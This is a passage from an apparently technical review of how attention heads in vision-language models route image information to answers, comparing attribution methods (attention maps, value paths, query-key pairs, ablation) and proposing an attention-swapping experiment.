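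Not all VLMs have heads that can be steered like this. The researchers found them in four sizes of Qwen3-VL and in Qwen2-VL, Ovis and InternVL, with peak success rates of 60–83%, but not in the LLaVA family or Bunny. They hypothesize that the difference may depend on whether the vision encoder was trained together with the language model. Ovis was trained this way and reached 68.7%, while Bunny, which kept the same encoder frozen, reached 8.3%. In Lietzow and colleagues' study, LLaVA-NeXT did shift attention between image and text, so a model may be able to control how much its heads attend to the image even if none of them can be steered from one region to another.

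Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, studied heads that find small details. A 4K photograph enters Qwen3.5-4B as about 8,100 image tokens, and the object in question may cover only a few of them. The researchers ranked the model's 128 full-attention heads by how strongly they favoured the marked evidence over other regions of the same size. (The model's other layers use a cheaper form of attention.)

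In one test, researchers selected eight attention heads using 96 questions from V\*, a benchmark about small objects, then measured the heads' effect on the other 95. The model had to choose an option immediately, without reasoning. Zeroing the eight heads cut accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8% (from 50 correct answers to 35), while zeroing random heads from the same layers left it at 52.6%. In a larger test with reasoning, on 1,396 questions from three benchmarks, zeroing four such heads cut accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while zeroing four random heads cut it to 73.5%.

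Zeroing a head removes both its attention pattern and the content it copies, so these results don't separate the effects of the two. Wang and colleagues argue that the model mainly struggles to select the evidence. They removed image tokens after the encoder had processed the whole picture. With only the tokens inside the evidence box, accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 60.1% for the full image and 38.0% for an equally large set of other tokens. The box therefore contains the content needed for the answer. But if selection were the main difficulty, removing the competing tokens should have raised accuracy noticeably. Some questions depend on the surroundings, so the loss of context may have offset a gain. On synthetic scenes with small objects, the same operation raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by 16.8 points.

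Their training experiment provides some evidence for the query-key path. They fine-tuned the model with an extra objective that rewarded ten of these heads for attending to the evidence whenever the reasoning stated a visual fact. The objective's gradient reached only those heads' query matrices. After the same reinforcement learning, this model scored 1.8 points higher than one fine-tuned without the objective (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.9). Raising attention from the same kind of heads to the whole image, rather than to the evidence, made almost no difference (74.2% against 74.1%).

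A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that deeper layers in several VLM families attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on V\*, the selected heads gave the evidence more attention than a uniform spread would have for 80% of correct answers and 55% of incorrect ones. Many of those errors probably came from the content the heads copied or from what later layers did with it.

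### Image content that reaches the answer through the question

The final position may attend very little to the image and still depend on its content. In that case, attention heads in earlier layers have copied the content to the question tokens, and the final position gets it by attending to those tokens.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs while they blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, a technique called attention knockout. They used a language model to compare the objects in each description with those in the description written without blocking. Because this model didn't match objects perfectly, the best F1 score they could expect was about 0.8. The score was still 0.4 when the generated words couldn't attend to the image, but it fell to zero when the generated words could and the prompt's words couldn't.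 They conclude that the prompt words "describe the image" come to hold a summary of the picture.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention in LLaVA models on six types of short question, nine layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the question to the image in the earliest layers lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60% of its original value. Doing so around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the question types. The early drop came mostly from blocking attention to parts of the image outside the relevant objects, and the later one from blocking attention to the objects themselves. Blocking the final position's attention to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, but blocking its attention to the image had little effect.

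These results show that models *can* use the route through the question, but they don't establish that models normally do. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested normal use by patching. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two pictures that called for different answers to the same question. During one run, they replaced the vectors at the question's words in all layers with those from the other run, while the image tokens kept their own. The table gives the share of answers that followed the question's words instead of the image tokens:

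| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Naming an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object | 0.0% | 89.9% |

The model therefore named objects by reading the image tokens directly, but it judged spatial relations from information that earlier layers had copied to the question. Which of the two it used for an object's position depended on the kind of picture. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object naming also relied more on the copied information, so the desk question, which lists three options, may rely on it too. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) similarly reports that spatial information is broadly present in VLMs but affects the answer only for some prompts, token positions and layers.

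Salazar and colleagues then blocked the final position from reading the image. Object naming got no worse, although patching had shown that it normally relies on that connection. The model evidently used the copy at the question's words instead. This is a serious problem for knockout studies, because blocking one route can make the model use another. Such a fallback may explain Zhang and colleagues' finding that the final position barely needs the image.

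Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, stop every position after the image from reading it. They point out that blocking only the word being generated is not enough for longer answers, because image content can still reach that word through earlier ones.

A value route can have two steps, in which the model copies image content to the question and then to the final position. A map of the final position's attention to the image misses this route because it shows only what that position reads directly. Rollout and VTRACE include it. A raw attention map that does not highlight the mug is therefore not evidence of an attention shortcut.

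But the patching results don't show whether the second step always works by copying, because Salazar and colleagues replaced whole vectors, which determine a word's key as well as its value.

*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) describes a related route in 14 VLMs that combines copying with a shift in attention. When a prompt contains several questions about the same scene, the words of the earlier questions collect image content. The model draws on those words as it processes the current question, then attends more to that question's target in the picture. In one scene, attention to the target rose from 2.5% to 18.4% for one question and from 0.59% to 19.8% for another. A value-path method would credit the target's tokens with the extra content but wouldn't show that the earlier questions had directed attention to them.

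### What each method would show

The table compares the main methods on four routes. V marks a cell supported by experiments on a VLM, T marks a cell supported only by experiments on text prompts, and I marks a cell inferred from how the method works.

| Method | Final position copies image content | Question words pass image content on | Image content changes where a later head attends | A word changes how much a head reads from the image |
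|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention map | Shows it, but also highlights sinks (V) | Misses it (I) | Misses it (I) | Shows a shift between two runs, but not its cause (V) |
| Summed value paths | Credit the image (V) | Credit the image (V) | Give the image too little credit (I) | Credit the word only for its own content (I) |
| Frozen feature graph | Credits the image (V) | Credits the image unless pruning removes the features (I) | Omits the cause of the shift (T) | Omits the cause of the shift (I) |
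| Attribution through the softmax | Credits the image (V) | Credits the image (I) | Credits the image, often too little (I) | Credits the word, often too little (I) |
| Query-key pairs | Explain why the head read the image, but not the effect of what it copied (I) | Explain each reading separately (I) | Name the features behind the shift (T) | Name the features behind the shift (I) |
| Ablation | Measures the effect (V) | Measures the effect, but blocking can trigger another route (V) | Measures the effect, but not the route (I) | Measures the effect of changing the word, but not the route (V) |

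A V doesn't mean the matter is settled. For example, the V for summed value paths is based on VTRACE's deletion and insertion tests, where results got much worse without the indirect routes. The evidence for the frozen graph comes from the experiment in which Yang and colleagues replaced Mars features with Earth features.

The methods differ most when image content changes where a later head attends, and the table has no V in that column. Its two T cells, including the one for the multiple-choice question, are based on evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Testing this case on a VLM requires questions for which researchers have measured how much of a cue's effect comes from attention weights and how much comes from values.

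### Exchanging attention patterns between two runs

Swapping attention patterns between two pictures could measure this. Picture 1 would be the desk photograph with the arrow, and picture 2 the same photograph without it. An experimenter would run the model on both and record all the attention weights, then run it on each picture again with the attention weights from the other. The model would compute everything else as usual.

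Write $F_{ab}$ for the lead of "B" over "A" with the attention weights from run $a$ and the content of picture $b$. The arrow's total effect splits into three parts:

$$F_{11} - F_{22} = \underbrace{(F_{12} - F_{22})}_{\text{attention weights}} + \underbrace{(F_{21} - F_{22})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(F_{11} - F_{12} - F_{21} + F_{22})}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

Suppose that "B" leads by 3 with the arrow and trails by 2 without it, so the total effect is 5. If "B" leads by 2 when the attention weights from the run with the arrow are inserted into the run without it, the weights account for 4. If "B" trails by 1.5 after the reverse swap, the content accounts for 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is the interaction.

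The attribution methods should then give different results for the arrow. Frozen attribution holds the weights of run 1 constant, so the most it can correctly assign to the arrow is $F_{11} - F_{12} = 1$. An attribution that goes through the softmax should come closer to 5, and ablation that replaces picture 1 with picture 2 should give exactly 5. Query-key pairs should trace the higher scores to features that carry the arrow's content. VTRACE's scores aren't in logits, but one could check over many cues whether they track $F_{11} - F_{12}$ or the total effect.

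Another version of the experiment would show the result in the model's answer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) used it on looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Attention weights from one run were inserted into a second run, whose prompt had different content at the position the first run attended to. The model then attended to the first run's position but read the second run's content there, which was neither run's original answer. With photographs, one picture could have an arrow pointing at a mug on the left, and the other an arrow pointing at a phone on the right, with a plant on the left. If inserting the first picture's attention weights makes the model answer "plant" for the second, the weights determined the location and the values supplied the object.

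There is no obvious technical obstacle to testing which attention shortcuts vision-language models use. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) loads Qwen3-VL-8B so that researchers can read and patch every attention weight. When no patch is applied, its procedure reproduces the model's ordinary letter scores almost exactly.

Zhao and colleagues already tried a form of this exchange on VLMs with their transfers between plain and contrast-enhanced scans. But such scans favour the value path, and the choice of questions probably inflated the effects. An experiment that could decide between the attribution methods would use cues that might redirect attention, choose questions without first checking whether the answer changes, and compare the measured effects with each method's scores.

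An experiment that exchanges attention weights between runs would also need controls, because weights from one run may not fit the content of another, and the mismatch alone could disturb the model. One control is to exchange the weights of many random sets of heads, and another is to exchange weights between two pictures that differ only in something irrelevant. If those exchanges change the answers just as often, the main result provides little evidence about the cue.

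The strawberry questions would be a good place to start, because Lietzow and colleagues identified only nine promoting heads in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, and the image tokens' values should already be the same for both questions. One could insert only the attention weights of those nine heads from the "here" run into the "usually" run. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the shift of attention was enough to decide it. If it stays "red", what these heads copy from the text probably matters more.
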